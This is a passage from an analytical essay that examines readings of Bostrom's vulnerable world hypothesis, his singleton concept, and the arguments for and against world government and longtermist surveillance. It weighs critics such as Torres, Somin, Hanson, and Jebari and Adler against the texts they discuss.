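Defenders can answer that much of this is conditional, and Bostrom does keep his firmest language for imagined cases. For example, he writes that if one person could start a pandemic, it "would be unacceptable" for even a single state to go without continuous surveillance or something equally reliable. Hardly anyone would object to a strong conclusion from so extreme an assumption. But his argument against waiting for a black ball to appear makes this answer less reassuring, because it means that the reason he gives applies today, weakened only by the chance that the hypothesis is false.

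Bostrom addresses the last sentence of the paper's main text to people who can influence policing or global governance. He writes that they should consider that fundamental changes in those areas "may be the only way" to protect civilization against black balls in general. On a literal reading, he is asking them to keep a possibility in mind, but it would be odd to leave them with that thought if he had no leaning at all. A neutral writer could just as well have ended by reminding them how hard it is to dismantle a surveillance state.

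### What the popular versions kept

In March 2019, months before the journal published the hypothesis, Bostrom discussed it publicly with Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster. Harris (2019), in *Will We Destroy the Future?*, lists "the possible need for 'turnkey totalitarianism'" among the topics of their conversation. In the paper, Bostrom uses that phrase to warn about surveillance systems built in advance. The word "possible" preserves some of his caution, but someone who read only this description could easily think he had said that humanity might need totalitarianism, rather than a system that could lead to it.

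A month later Bostrom spoke with Chris Anderson at TED. In the transcript, Amara's *How civilization could destroy itself*, he says that there are two general ways to stabilize the world, preventive policing and global governance, and that "we probably would need both". He introduces the surveillance necklace with a joke, suggesting that people call it the "freedom tag" "to make it go down better". He never mentions a pro tanto reason or says that he is leaving the overall balance open.

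Bostrom warned the audience more bluntly than he warns readers of the paper. When Anderson suggested that humanity would eventually have to centralize power, Bostrom stressed the "huge downsides" and "massive risks" of both mass surveillance and global governance. He said he was "just pointing out" that these could be the only ways to survive a black ball.

Anderson said that humanity could no longer race ahead with technology and ignore the consequences. Bostrom disagreed, calling that approach "a very tempting option" that "might work", though it would leave civilization exposed. This suggests he did not think surveillance was already necessary. But he also told Anderson that if humanity solved both problems of governance, it could draw every ball from the urn and "benefit greatly".

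The Aeon article that Bostrom and van der Merwe published in 2021 keeps more of the paper's caution than the TED conversation does. They again call the hypothesis an open question and "offer no judgment" on the balance of the arguments. They go further than the paper in admitting that the remedies are unattractive, writing that "none of this seems very appealing" and that many people, themselves included, find stronger surveillance and global governance difficult to stomach. They also drop several passages that make Bostrom sound favourable, including the phrase "considerable reason", the claim that readers should become more favourable, and the suggestion that a greater risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting.

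The Aeon ending, however, is stronger than the paper's. In the paper, fundamental changes to policing and governance may be the only way to achieve "a general ability" to stabilize civilization. In Aeon, they might be "the only way to stabilise our civilisation". Without "a general ability", the sentence seems to rule out narrower measures. The authors partly correct this in the sentence before, where they say that narrower measures protect against some dangers, perhaps temporarily. But the shorter version is easier to quote on its own, and Cremer and Kemp quote it.

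### What Bostrom has said since

Soon after the TED conversation, Bostrom commented on the paper for Oxford's student newspaper, Cherwell. The article, *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, begins by reporting that he had "argued in favour of mass surveillance", but later quotes him as saying that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He said it observes that two features of the present world order would leave civilization vulnerable to a black ball, and that a general ability to deal with this would require extremely effective policing backed by mass surveillance.

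The word "exactly" is well chosen, because a flat denial would have been hard to reconcile with Bostrom's claim that the hypothesis gives people a considerable reason to want such powers. The newspaper also reported that he had suggested "we implement" a system of freedom tags, but according to the transcript, he had asked the audience to imagine one.

By 2023 Bostrom was talking about surveillance mainly as a danger. In the UnHerd interview *How AI will lead to tyranny* (2023), he said that a "global totalitarian surveillance dystopia" could count as an existential catastrophe if it were bad enough and nobody could ever overthrow it. Governments had long been able to collect people's calls and messages, he said, but could do little with so much material. With AI, they could work out what every citizen thought of the current leader and send each one a tailored message. He added that a powerful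 regime that combined this with facial recognition and credit card records might make itself immune to overthrow.

This is consistent with the 2019 paper, in which he also warns about despots, but it shows that he regards the technology behind the Panopticon as a serious threat in its own right. In 2026 he still judged that civilization was not quite vulnerable yet, so in his view the conditions under which he would call surveillance necessary had not arrived.

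### How other people have read the paper

The published readings range from jokes to close criticism. The Next Web's *Oxford philosopher's newest hypothesis predicts the rise of super villains* (2019) was based on a draft of the paper and appeared a day before the TED conversation. Futurism and Business Insider (2019) reported on the conversation. In *Existential security* (2023), the security scholars Hobson and Corry discuss the paper while asking what happens when researchers treat humanity as something for governments to secure. Cremer and Kemp give the paper the most attention, using it as their main example of how existential risk research could do harm.

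| Reader | What the reader alleges | What Bostrom wrote |
|---|---|---|
| The Next Web | "All we need to do is" stop Google, agree on morals, create a surveillance state and establish a world government | These are four possible responses, and restricting technology and changing motives hold "only limited promise" |
| Futurism | Total surveillance is something "Bostrom is proposing" | The Panopticon is a picture of what very intensive surveillance "could look like" |
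| Cremer and Kemp | He "argues for the need for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance and policing systems" | Civilization would need them for a "general capacity" to stop individuals from causing mass destruction |
| Cremer and Kemp | Policing and surveillance are his "preferred solution" | He gives "no judgment" on the overall balance and suggests starting with partial measures |
| Hobson and Corry | He advocates "the urgency of extensive exceptional measures" | In some scenarios the system would have to exist before the dangerous technology does |

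The press readings in the table are false. The writer at The Next Web presented a list of alternatives as a list of required steps, though the same article correctly says that Bostrom "isn't endorsing the view as correct". Neither the paper nor the conversation supports Futurism's word "proposing". Futurism was more accurate when it wrote that he seemed to prefer constant surveillance to the end of civilization, if those were the only choices. Business Insider conveyed his caution better than either, reporting that he said mass surveillance "could be one of the only ways" to save humanity.

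Bostrom argues that civilization needs ubiquitous surveillance for one purpose, general protection against black balls that anybody could use. Cremer and Kemp's phrase "argues for the need" is fair if the reader supplies that condition. When they quote the "Policy Implications" box, they say that dealing with black balls "would require" the system, but leave out the words about a general capacity. They also don't mention that Bostrom's next point is about targeted alternatives.

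The phrase "preferred solution" is harder to defend. Bostrom does prefer policing and global governance as answers to a theoretical problem, because he thinks they are the only responses, of those he considers, that could work in every case. As policy, however, he suggests beginning with partial measures "rather than directly trying to bring about" extremely effective policing or strong global governance.

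Cremer and Kemp also misreport Bostrom's view on halting technology. They write that he considers discontinuing "certain technological developments" to be "hardly realistic" and so costly that it would be a catastrophe in itself. He and van der Merwe wrote those words about "ceasing all technological development". Bostrom favours limits on particular lines of research, though he doubts that they would be enough. The mistake matters because Cremer and Kemp then say that this way of thinking traps humanity between ubiquitous surveillance and an end to technological progress, when Bostrom offers many options between the two.

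The critics mainly worry that an aspiring autocrat could use Bostrom's paper to justify weakening democratic institutions, and an autocrat could do that whether or not Bostrom endorsed ubiquitous surveillance.

Hobson and Corry object to governments meeting risks, which may be distant and uncertain, with powers meant for threats, which are direct and looming. They are partly right about Bostrom. He wants to change the background conditions that would make a disaster possible, and he thinks some preparations might have to come before anyone can identify the danger. But he does not say that governments must hurry to build the Panopticon, and his proposals for action now are modest. Hobson and Corry also cite Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic sign of where an "uncritical embrace of security logics and practices" may lead. "Uncritical" is too strong, since Bostrom warns that his system could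 entrench despots. The word is fairer as a criticism of his emphasis, because he spends far longer on the disasters surveillance could prevent than on the harm it could do to people.

In *on the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, the writer disputes several of Bostrom's premises but summarises him more carefully than most critics do. The writer takes Bostrom to think that, to the extent the hypothesis is true, "we should consider implementing" worldwide surveillance. This is nearly right, but Bostrom asks people with influence to consider that such changes may be the only general protection, which is a little less than asking them to consider making the changes.

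Some of Bostrom's defenders make the opposite mistake and treat the whole paper as exploratory. Balwit answers Torres that such papers are exploratory, which is true of the urn analogy and the four types of vulnerability. But Bostrom published the paper in a policy journal, gave practical recommendations on biotechnology and ended by telling influential people what they should bear in mind.

It is unclear what Bostrom would decide if he weighed everything. His remark that a greater risk of totalitarianism "might be worth accepting" suggests that he could favour building the system in advance. But he told Anderson that carrying on without such a system might work, and he told UnHerd that a surveillance state nobody could overthrow might be as final as extinction. His answer would depend on how the probabilities of these two disasters compare, and he has not said how likely he thinks either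 is.

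## Is the singleton a proposal for world government?

Bostrom has never proposed a world government. He introduced the singleton as a concept for comparing possible futures, and a world government is only one form a singleton could take. But he also predicts that some kind of singleton will probably arise, and he gives reasons for wanting a good one. Readers who don't separate these claims can easily mistake him for an advocate of a world state.

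### What counts as a singleton

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency would have two powers that the United Nations lacks. It could prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it could control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

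A world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton, though not if independent space colonies were within reach. A machine so intelligent that nobody could thwart it could also be one. Bostrom also gives the example of a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow the code and can check who else does, outsiders gain by joining. The code might then spread to everybody and coordinate behaviour worldwide without a government.

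A singleton could also leave most of life unregulated. People with very different goals already live together in liberal democracies, and Bostrom imagines a machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise goes almost unnoticed. All singletons share the ability to solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain from acting together but each has a reason not to.

The concept of a singleton covers both a world republic and a world dictatorship, which limits what anyone can conclude from it. The difference between the two is much of what people care about in politics. The definition is also more worrying than the gentler examples suggest, because an agency that can prevent every internal threat to its supremacy could stop its subjects from ever dissolving it.

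### Why Bostrom expects one

Bostrom's "singleton hypothesis" is that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He calls this an open question but thinks it more likely true than not. His main evidence is that people have lived in ever larger political units, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and that states now join regional alliances and international organisations. If the trend continues, it ends in a single unit. But the trend has not been smooth. When the European empires broke up after 1945, dozens of new states replaced a few very large ones, and the United Nations grew from 51 members to 193.

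Better surveillance, lie detection and AI might help one authority gain control, while strong encryption might make a highly centralised singleton harder to establish. A war fought with weapons of mass destruction might persuade people that they needed a singleton, much as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Bostrom thinks that a singleton, once formed, might last for ever if surveillance and mind control allowed it to suppress every challenge from within.

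The hypothesis covers every form of singleton and sets no date, so it is a much weaker claim than saying a world government is on its way. People can also predict a world government without wanting one. Robin Hanson, the economist who answered a draft of Bostrom's 2019 paper, writes in *Beware Competent World Govt* that a world government seems pretty likely eventually, and he has long worried about it.

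### Whether one would be good

Bostrom writes that singletons could be "good, bad, or neutral". A good one could end arms races, which are expensive even when they don't lead to war. It could stop rival powers from using up the resources of space in a race to colonise it. It could also keep a state or small group from using a technological lead to harm everyone else, although he points out that such a group might form a singleton itself.

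The main danger is that the singleton could be a bad one. When a state adopts ruinous policies today, its neighbours may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, and reformers can point to countries that do better. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures. Some types of singleton would also add costly layers of bureaucracy, and an attempt to create one by force could start a conflict with the powers that resisted it. Bostrom notes that trying to prevent a singleton could sometimes be dangerous too. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

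Bostrom makes a stronger case for a singleton in an earlier paper, *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He supposes that people learn to copy their minds onto computers. Copies could multiply almost instantly, so the most efficient kinds of mind would soon outnumber the rest. Some minds might hand over arithmetic, language and even personal decisions to specialised modules until nothing conscious remained. Others might stay conscious but do nothing except drab, repetitive work. In either case, minds that still spent time on friendship, art or games would lose out.

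A country could try to protect such minds by taxing the efficient kinds and subsidising the others. But it would become less productive than countries without such a policy, and competition from them would then undo what the policy had achieved. Only an authority without outside rivals could sustain it. Bostrom concludes that if evolution is heading this way, humanity can avoid the outcome only by creating a singleton. The measures he says a singleton might take include a ban on creating beings with psychopathic tendencies or values hostile to humans, which would give it a say in who may exist.

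He qualifies this conclusion by saying that nobody knows whether evolution is heading that way. Even if it is, he says, which policies people should promote now is "a separate question", because a singleton would reduce some risks but might increase others, such as the risk that an oppressive regime becomes global and permanent.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers how a singleton might arise without anyone's agreement. If one AI project got far enough ahead of the others, it might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take control of the world. If the AI's goals were bad, nobody could then correct them. More hopefully, Bostrom also suggests that a patient singleton that took existential risk seriously could eventually achieve an enormous amount from a modest technological start, because it would have no opponents.

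### Why people read it as advocacy

Bostrom expects a good singleton to solve the problems that worry existential risk researchers most, including arms races and the misuse of a technological lead. Anyone who accepts his view that preventing existential catastrophe should be a global priority therefore has a motive to want one.

The 2019 paper strengthens the impression because Bostrom applies his pro tanto reason for global governance to any regime capable of decisive action, "whether based on unilateral hegemonic strength or powerful multilateral institutions". Since he and van der Merwe equate such governance with a singleton, the same reason supports a singleton, even one imposed by a single superpower. Critics are right that his argument allows for this, but they would be wrong to say that he calls for it, since he offers no constitution, no route to a world state and no overall judgement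 that people should seek one.

By contrast, IEET's *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, a talk published by a technology ethics institute, openly advocates transnational governance. The speaker says "we need to build" a "global forebrain" that can foresee risks and respond to them. The speaker complains that people in the same circles see only the harm governments do, and says that the average person fared worse in Somalia without a government than under Stalin at his worst.

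### One world or none

The idea that safety requires a single authority is centuries older than existential risk research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) describes Dante's early fourteenth-century argument that humanity needs a universal monarch, because when two equal rulers quarrel, somebody with authority over both must judge between them. In 1651, Thomas Hobbes argued that individuals needed a sovereign to protect them from one another, but he did not extend the argument to states. He thought people could live tolerably in a world of rival states because each state protected the industry of its own subjects.

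The atomic bomb undermined Hobbes's reason, because a state that could not protect its cities could protect little else. In 1946 Albert Einstein, Niels Bohr, Robert Oppenheimer and others argued in a short book, *One World or None*, that the bomb would not stay secret and that no adequate defence against it existed. They concluded that nations would have to put it under common control or face ruin.

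That June the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from the uranium mines onwards, and would inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto, and the plan failed. Most of the scientists who had built the bomb favoured proposals of this kind, as Bostrom notes, but by then they had little influence.

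The authority proposed in the Baruch Plan would have been far weaker than a singleton, because it would have had no power over taxes, borders or ordinary laws. Even so, neither side trusted the other enough to disarm or submit to inspection.

Other writers were willing to accept world government without consent. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, cite James Burnham, an American political theorist who argued in 1947 that nuclear weapons would lead either to the destruction of civilization or to a world empire with a complete monopoly on them. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the years when only the United States had the bomb as a chance to form a singleton. The United States could have tried to do so by threatening or attacking any country that began a nuclear programme, or by trading its monopoly for a strong international government.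 He calls the second course more benign.

### Kant's fear and Deudney's alternative

Immanuel Kant gave the classic warning that a world state would suppress its subjects' freedom and still fail to keep order. In 1795 he wrote that laws lose their force as a government extends its range, and that "a soulless despotism" crushes the seeds of goodness and finally lapses into anarchy. He preferred a voluntary federation of free republics, though he also regarded a world republic as the ideal.

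Scholars disagree about what Kant feared about a world state. *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* reports that Pauline Kleingeld takes him to oppose only a world state formed by violence, while Arthur Ripstein thinks the passage expresses his rejection of colonialism. The article argues that a violent origin cannot be what makes a state despotic, since Kant conceded that civil society usually began in violence. If that is right, his warning also applies to a world state formed peacefully.

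Jean-Jacques Rousseau objected to the means of creating a federation of Europe. He thought that only a revolution could create one, and that the revolution might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent "for ages". Bostrom gives much the same warning about creating a singleton by force.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney has looked for an arrangement that avoids both war and despotism. In *The Philadelphian system* (online 2009), he describes "negarchy", in which the parts of a system restrain one another. He places it between anarchy, in which nobody has authority over states, and hierarchy, in which one power rules the rest. His example is the American Union from 1787 to 1861. In *Bounding Power*, he extends the idea to the whole world and argues that political liberty cannot survive without new kinds of global union.

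Jebari and Adler explain how he would apply this to nuclear weapons. States would take most of them out of service, keep the remaining parts separate and slow down the procedures for using them. Several independent authorities would have to agree before anyone could launch, so no central body would acquire the arsenals the states had given up.

The American union held together for more than seventy years without a central tyrant, but it also kept millions of people in slavery and broke down in a war that killed more than 600,000. Deudney's global version might or might not be a singleton. Bostrom counts a stable alliance of leading powers as one, but Deudney's purpose is to prevent any agency from having unchecked supremacy.

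People still make the nuclear argument for world government. In *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, Lewis-Jones (2025) surveys several versions, including Deudney's, and thinks that states' attachment to their existing identities is an obstacle.

### The case against a world government

Ilya Somin, a law professor, supports free trade and a strong presumption in favour of open borders, and opposes world government for related reasons. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he argues that the freedom to leave a country is often worth more than a vote. One ballot almost never changes an election, so voters have little reason to study the issues, whereas people choosing where to live have good reason to learn about their options. Under a world government, people would have nowhere else to go, and they would be voting on global affairs, which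 they would understand even less well than those of their own country.

Somin adds that governments now compete for businesses and workers, and copy policies that succeed elsewhere. A world government would have no rivals to compete with or copy. A federal constitution might preserve some variety, but he thinks the history of the United States, Canada and Australia shows that central governments tend to gain power, especially in crises. He concedes that a world state might open its internal borders and so give many people more choice about where to live.

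His gravest worry is despotism. He imagines a democratic world government with a 1 per cent chance of turning into a dictatorship in any given year, and says that this adds up to a 37 per cent chance over a century. The correct figure is higher:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63 per cent.

Somin has mistakenly given the chance that democracy survives, which weakens his own case, though the 1 per cent is only an illustration. He guesses that the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two of founding a world government is far below half. But he thinks such a regime could outlast any previous one because it would have no free neighbours to defeat it or inspire its subjects. A world tyranny with a nuclear monopoly could also bomb a rebellious city without fear of retaliation. The economist Bryan Caplan similarly called movement towards world government the great political danger on Econlib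 (2005).

Somin would rely instead on agreements between a few major powers. Each is so large that the agreement would collapse without its contribution, so none can expect to benefit from the others' efforts while doing nothing. This works well for greenhouse gases, most of which come from a handful of economies, but less well for Bostrom's worst case, in which one small country's failure to stop one person could lead to billions of deaths. Somin does not rule out that a world government might be the only solution to some grave danger.

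Hanson also worries about putting everything under one authority, which he calls a single point of failure. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he adds that a world government might decay. Large software systems become so tangled with age that engineers eventually replace them, legal codes grow more complicated, and older firms grow more slowly. But industries with many competitors and whole ecosystems keep innovating, because new firms and species replace those that fail. He leaves open whether global governance is more like the systems that decay or those that keep innovating. A study he later added to the piece, co-written by Luke Kemp, the critic of existential risk research, found that ancient states also became more fragile with age.

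These are analogies, and they also count against the fear of a permanent tyranny, since a regime that decays may eventually fall. But if a world government took the whole world economy down with it, no other societies would be left to carry on as they do when an empire falls today.

A competent world government might be worse than an incompetent one. Hanson has long promoted "futarchy", a system in which people choose goals and betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve them. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he imagines a world futarchy told to preserve itself and keep its residents happy. It might block every rival while its population lived comfortably but shrank to nothing. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, his reply to Bostrom, he doubts more generally that anyone can reliably weigh extreme, unlikely scenarios that favour more government against equally extreme ones that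 favour less.

### The case for a world system of governance

Karim Jebari and Julia Adler, who wrote their paper for a Swedish research institute, use international relations theory to defend the "time of perils hypothesis". According to this hypothesis, the risk of extinction is unusually high now and will remain so for a few centuries, but will then fall permanently to a very low level. Longtermist arithmetic depends heavily on some such fall. Toby Ord puts the risk of extinction or irreversible collapse at one in six this century, and if that never changed, the chance of disaster within a thousand years would be

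1 − (5/6)¹⁰ ≈ 0.84, or 84 per cent.

Jebari and Adler think that a "world system of governance" could reduce the risk. They mean global institutions that make war between states much less likely, use authority that people regard as legitimate to settle disputes, and make cooperation far easier. The system could be a world state or a union of independent states somewhat like the European Union.

Jebari and Adler expect a world government to reduce existential risk mainly by ending the rivalry between great powers. The Soviet Union, for example, built a biological weapons programme that could produce up to 90 tons of smallpox, and one of its facilities accidentally released anthrax in 1979. Governments that trusted one another could also share vaccines in a pandemic, or build a system for deflecting asteroids without fearing its misuse. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that a world government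 would have only about twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction as the American government has now, because it would have about twenty times as many citizens. Jebari and Adler answer that the benefit would come from removing the causes of war and arms races, whatever the new government's priorities were.

This reply succeeds, but partly because of how they define the system. A system that by definition prevents wars and secures cooperation will almost certainly reduce the risks from war and lack of cooperation. It is harder to say whether such a system will ever exist.

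Jebari and Adler rely on several theories that predict a singleton. Alexander Wendt argues that people and states will keep struggling for recognition as equals until a world state guarantees it, perhaps in about 200 years. Liberal theorists expect trade, democracy and international institutions to reinforce one another until war between states becomes almost impossible. Jebari and Adler point out that global trade rose from about 25 per cent of world GDP in 1972 to about 63 per cent in 2022, but fifty years of growth is weak evidence that states will unite politically centuries from now.

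John Mearsheimer, a leading realist, doubts that states will submit to institutions that others can use against them, and thinks that oceans prevent any one power from dominating the globe. Jebari and Adler reply that nuclear-powered fleets, drones and cyber weapons are making oceans less of a barrier. If so, conquest becomes more likely, but a conqueror would not necessarily have the legitimacy that their definition requires.

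They also restrict their argument to extinction, so a system could pass their test and still end in a permanent world tyranny. They count it in the system's favour that several theorists expect it to be stable, because their argument works only if the risk stays low. Somin fears a world government because that same stability would make it very hard to remove if it went wrong.

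## Does longtermism license totalitarian control, as Torres argues?

Émile Torres argues that longtermism could lead sincere people to support mass surveillance, violence and even nuclear war, because it places so much value on the future that almost any way of protecting it can seem justified. Somin's case against a world government, by contrast, would apply whatever its founders believed.

Some versions of longtermism set no fixed limit on what people may do for the sake of the future. But longtermism doesn't require anyone to favour surveillance, and Bostrom's argument for surveillance doesn't depend on longtermism.

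### From a vast future to extreme measures

Torres made this case in Current Affairs and Aeon in 2021 and in the New Statesman in 2023. Torres doesn't list the premises in any of the essays, but together they suggest the following argument.

1. If humanity survives and spreads through space, the future could contain an astronomical amount of value.
2. The right act is whichever one produces the most value, so no act is wrong in itself.
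3. An act that does terrible harm now could therefore be right if it made that future slightly more likely.
4. Mass surveillance and preemptive violence could be acts of this kind, and prominent longtermists have already kept them among the options.
5. Powerful people are coming to accept longtermism and might act on it.

Most longtermists accept that the first premise could be true. The second premise comes from utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the most wellbeing. Torres concedes in the New Statesman that most utilitarians think murder nearly always makes things worse, but objects that they see nothing inherently wrong with it.

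Torres borrows an illustration from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. An American president learns that somebody in Germany has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who or where this person is, so the president considers killing everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons. On Bostrom's estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth, removing the danger is worth

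10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives,

or ten billion, more than a hundred times the population of Germany. Häggström meant this as a warning about following the arithmetic too far. He supports longtermism himself, as Balwit points out.

Torres grew up in a religious community that expected the end of the world, and later studied utopian movements that became violent. According to the New Statesman essay, these movements shared a vision of a future with almost unlimited value and a willingness to let the end justify the means. In Farsight's *Treacherous Utopia*, which presents Torres alongside a defender of longtermism, Torres cites Nazi Germany and the Taiping rebellion, a religious uprising in nineteenth-century China that killed more than 30 million people.

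These examples are weak evidence because Torres chose them from movements that became violent. To test whether the two ingredients cause violence, Torres would also have to count the movements that had both and stayed peaceful. In the 1820s, for example, Robert Owen's followers hoped to remake society for the greatest happiness of everyone, and their communes collapsed without a massacre. The Nazis also weren't utilitarians in any strict sense, since a utilitarian has to count a Jew's or a Pole's happiness as fully as a German's.

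### What Torres used to propose

Torres was once a longtermist and spent several months at Cambridge's existential risk centre before turning against longtermism in 2019. In his paper on the vulnerable world hypothesis, published that year, Bostrom cites a 2018 work by Torres when he says that stronger surveillance and global governance could have benefits besides preventing devastation. He puts "cf." before the reference, which only invites a comparison and doesn't indicate that Torres agreed with him.

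The work is probably Torres's *Superintelligence and the future of governance* (2019), a book chapter that bibliographies date differently. Torres argued that new technologies were giving small groups unprecedented power to attack. Some scholars had proposed that states become a little "less liberal" and adopt mass surveillance. Torres called this problematic because the same technologies were weakening states' ability to enforce the law. Torres saw only one plausible solution, a "supersingleton" run by a friendly superintelligence, meaning a machine far more intelligent than people and well disposed towards them.

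Torres therefore doubted that surveillance would be enough and suggested a ruler more powerful than any state. This shows how someone can reach a drastic proposal by worrying about terrorists with powerful weapons, whether or not they also care about people a billion years from now. It doesn't discredit Torres's later essays, since people are entitled to change their minds.

### Belfield's reply: surveillance targets the wrong people

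Haydn Belfield's *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021) predates the three essays and answers an earlier short book in which Torres made the same charge. Belfield thinks longtermists can reject Bostrom's surveillance because it would target the wrong people. State militaries and large companies have created most of the existential risks so far, including nuclear weapons and climate change, and he expects them to create the next ones through AI and biotechnology. He considers the risk from individuals and small groups much smaller, so the benefit of watching everybody would be too small to justify it.

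This shows that a person can accept longtermism and still oppose mass surveillance. Belfield could have added that the High-tech Panopticon would give more power to states, which he regards as a main source of the danger. But his threat model is no reason to resist global governance. If states and companies are the problem, somebody has to restrain them, and Belfield himself recommends strong arms control.

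His objection to surveillance also depends on facts that could change. If almost anyone could make a germ that kills billions, individuals would become a main source of risk and his reason for opposing surveillance would disappear. Belfield raises the similar case of a world where anyone with a microwave could have a nuclear weapon, and asks whether longtermists would then have to restrict liberty. He doesn't answer yes or no, but says that such hard cases are a problem for every form of consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results, and that longtermists don't have to be consequentialists.

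Belfield also denies that longtermists are committed to a particular utopia. He points to Toby Ord's idea of a "Long Reflection", in which humanity would take time to decide its future. People might decide never to leave Earth or alter their bodies, and longtermists would not necessarily regard that as a failure. This makes longtermists look much less like people fighting for a promised utopia. But supporters of the Long Reflection want humanity to put off radical enhancement and large-scale space settlement until it is over. Someone would have to stop impatient people and governments from going ahead, and Belfield doesn't say who.

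Others in the movement also dislike Bostrom's remedy. The post *on the vulnerable world hypothesis* argues against it partly because few people want to cause a global catastrophe. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, another post on the effective altruists' forum, also attacks the remedy. A reader who defends Bostrom there says Bostrom would agree that surveillance and totalitarianism pose "astronomical risks". Torres can fairly cite Bostrom as a longtermist who takes surveillance seriously, but not as representative of longtermists in general.

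### Balwit's reply: Torres leaves out the qualifications

Balwit's best example of Torres quoting selectively is Bostrom's line that "priority number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk. Torres omits the opening words, "For standard utilitarians". Bostrom was working out what utilitarians should think, and Balwit says Bostrom isn't a consequentialist.

In another passage Bostrom calls a collapse of civilization from which humanity recovers "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Balwit complains that Torres leaves out the next sentence, in which Bostrom suggests that people should perhaps regard both such a collapse and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad".

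In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres reprints much of Balwit's essay and answers it paragraph by paragraph. Torres claims to be criticising the view Bostrom sets out rather than Bostrom himself, so it doesn't matter whether Bostrom accepts it. Torres also thinks the words "unimaginably bad" hardly matter in Bostrom's writing as a whole, whereas existential risk and the maxipok rule matter a great deal. Balwit says that Torres treats philosophy papers as practical advice. Torres replies that existential risk researchers want to change the world, and that they have already influenced people as powerful as Elon Musk.

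Balwit is right about the missing words, which make the passage a claim about what one moral theory implies rather than a statement of Bostrom's own priorities. Torres's reply is reasonable up to a point, because a view can be dangerous even if the person describing it doesn't hold it. But the criticism then applies to utilitarian longtermism, which many longtermists reject, and the warning that longtermism itself is dangerous needs further support.

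Torres also doesn't keep to the distinction. Later in the same piece, Torres makes a claim about Bostrom, writing that he "has literally argued" that people should seriously consider a global, invasive surveillance system. This slightly overstates what Bostrom wrote.

Torres quotes the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer, who says longtermism can provide "a rationale for doing almost anything" that helps humanity survive long enough to spread beyond Earth. Singer's agreement carries some weight because he accepts utilitarian reasoning himself. But it isn't independent support, since he credits the point to Torres.

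### Brennan's reply: separate beliefs and hypothetical cases

Torres later extended the criticism to seven overlapping outlooks in Silicon Valley, for which Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru coined the term "TESCREAL". These outlooks include longtermism, effective altruism and transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, Brennan grants that the label picks out some shared assumptions. For example, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both expect advanced AI to determine humanity's future, though Yudkowsky wants to stop it and Andreessen wants to speed it up.

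Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all. A person can worry about AI without wanting to settle the stars or live inside a computer. This objection weakens Torres's argument about surveillance, which applies only to people who accept both the vast future and the idea that the end justifies the means. Someone who gives to pandemic prevention and also believes in human rights accepts only the first.

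Brennan also argues that philosophers of every school invent repugnant thought experiments and that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on these. The conduct Torres complains about is mostly raising money, advising governments and courting influential people, which all social movements do.

But Brennan makes an admission that helps Torres. Brennan accepts that the danger arises because effective altruists try to live by some of their conclusions, whereas most ethicists ignore theirs outside the classroom. Effective altruists talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument to a monstrous conclusion. Brennan thinks they are right to refuse, since someone who believes a genocide is justified has almost certainly made a mistake. But Brennan also says that it is hard to find a principled place to stop, and that people change the subject when asked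 how they chose where to stop.

Brennan then makes the same charge against Torres. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and has called for humanity "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Brennan cannot see how anyone could enforce the moratorium without threatening military force. This suggests that anyone who wants to stop a technology everywhere will face the problem of enforcement, whatever they think about future people. It doesn't defend longtermism, since both policies could be dangerous. Brennan goes too far in concluding that Torres and the longtermists disagree only about what utopia should look like, because Torres also denies that preventing the loss of people who would otherwise never exist could make up for harming people who do.

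### The case for surveillance doesn't need future people

Torres treats Bostrom's 2019 paper as a product of longtermism, and Belfield replies that longtermists needn't accept its argument. Both overlook that the argument hardly depends on longtermism.

Bostrom distinguishes two versions of the vulnerable world hypothesis and sets aside the one about existential catastrophe. The version he uses is about "devastation", and his threshold of 15 per cent of humanity killed is about 1.2 billion people, all of them alive when the disaster strikes. He thinks people who value national independence might reasonably accept a world government if the only alternative were something like a nuclear holocaust.

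Suppose that worldwide surveillance would reduce the chance of such a disaster in the next few decades by ten percentage points. The expected saving is

0.10 × 1.2 billion = 120 million lives.

A person who gives no weight to future generations still has to decide whether privacy is worth more than that. They might reject the ten-point estimate, or hold that people have rights no sum of benefits can override, but rejecting longtermism wouldn't help them decide. Neither refuting longtermism nor successfully defending it would show that surveillance is wrong.

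Bostrom's interest in humanity's distant future may well explain why he looked for black balls, but people can evaluate his argument without sharing that interest.

### How longtermism could raise the price

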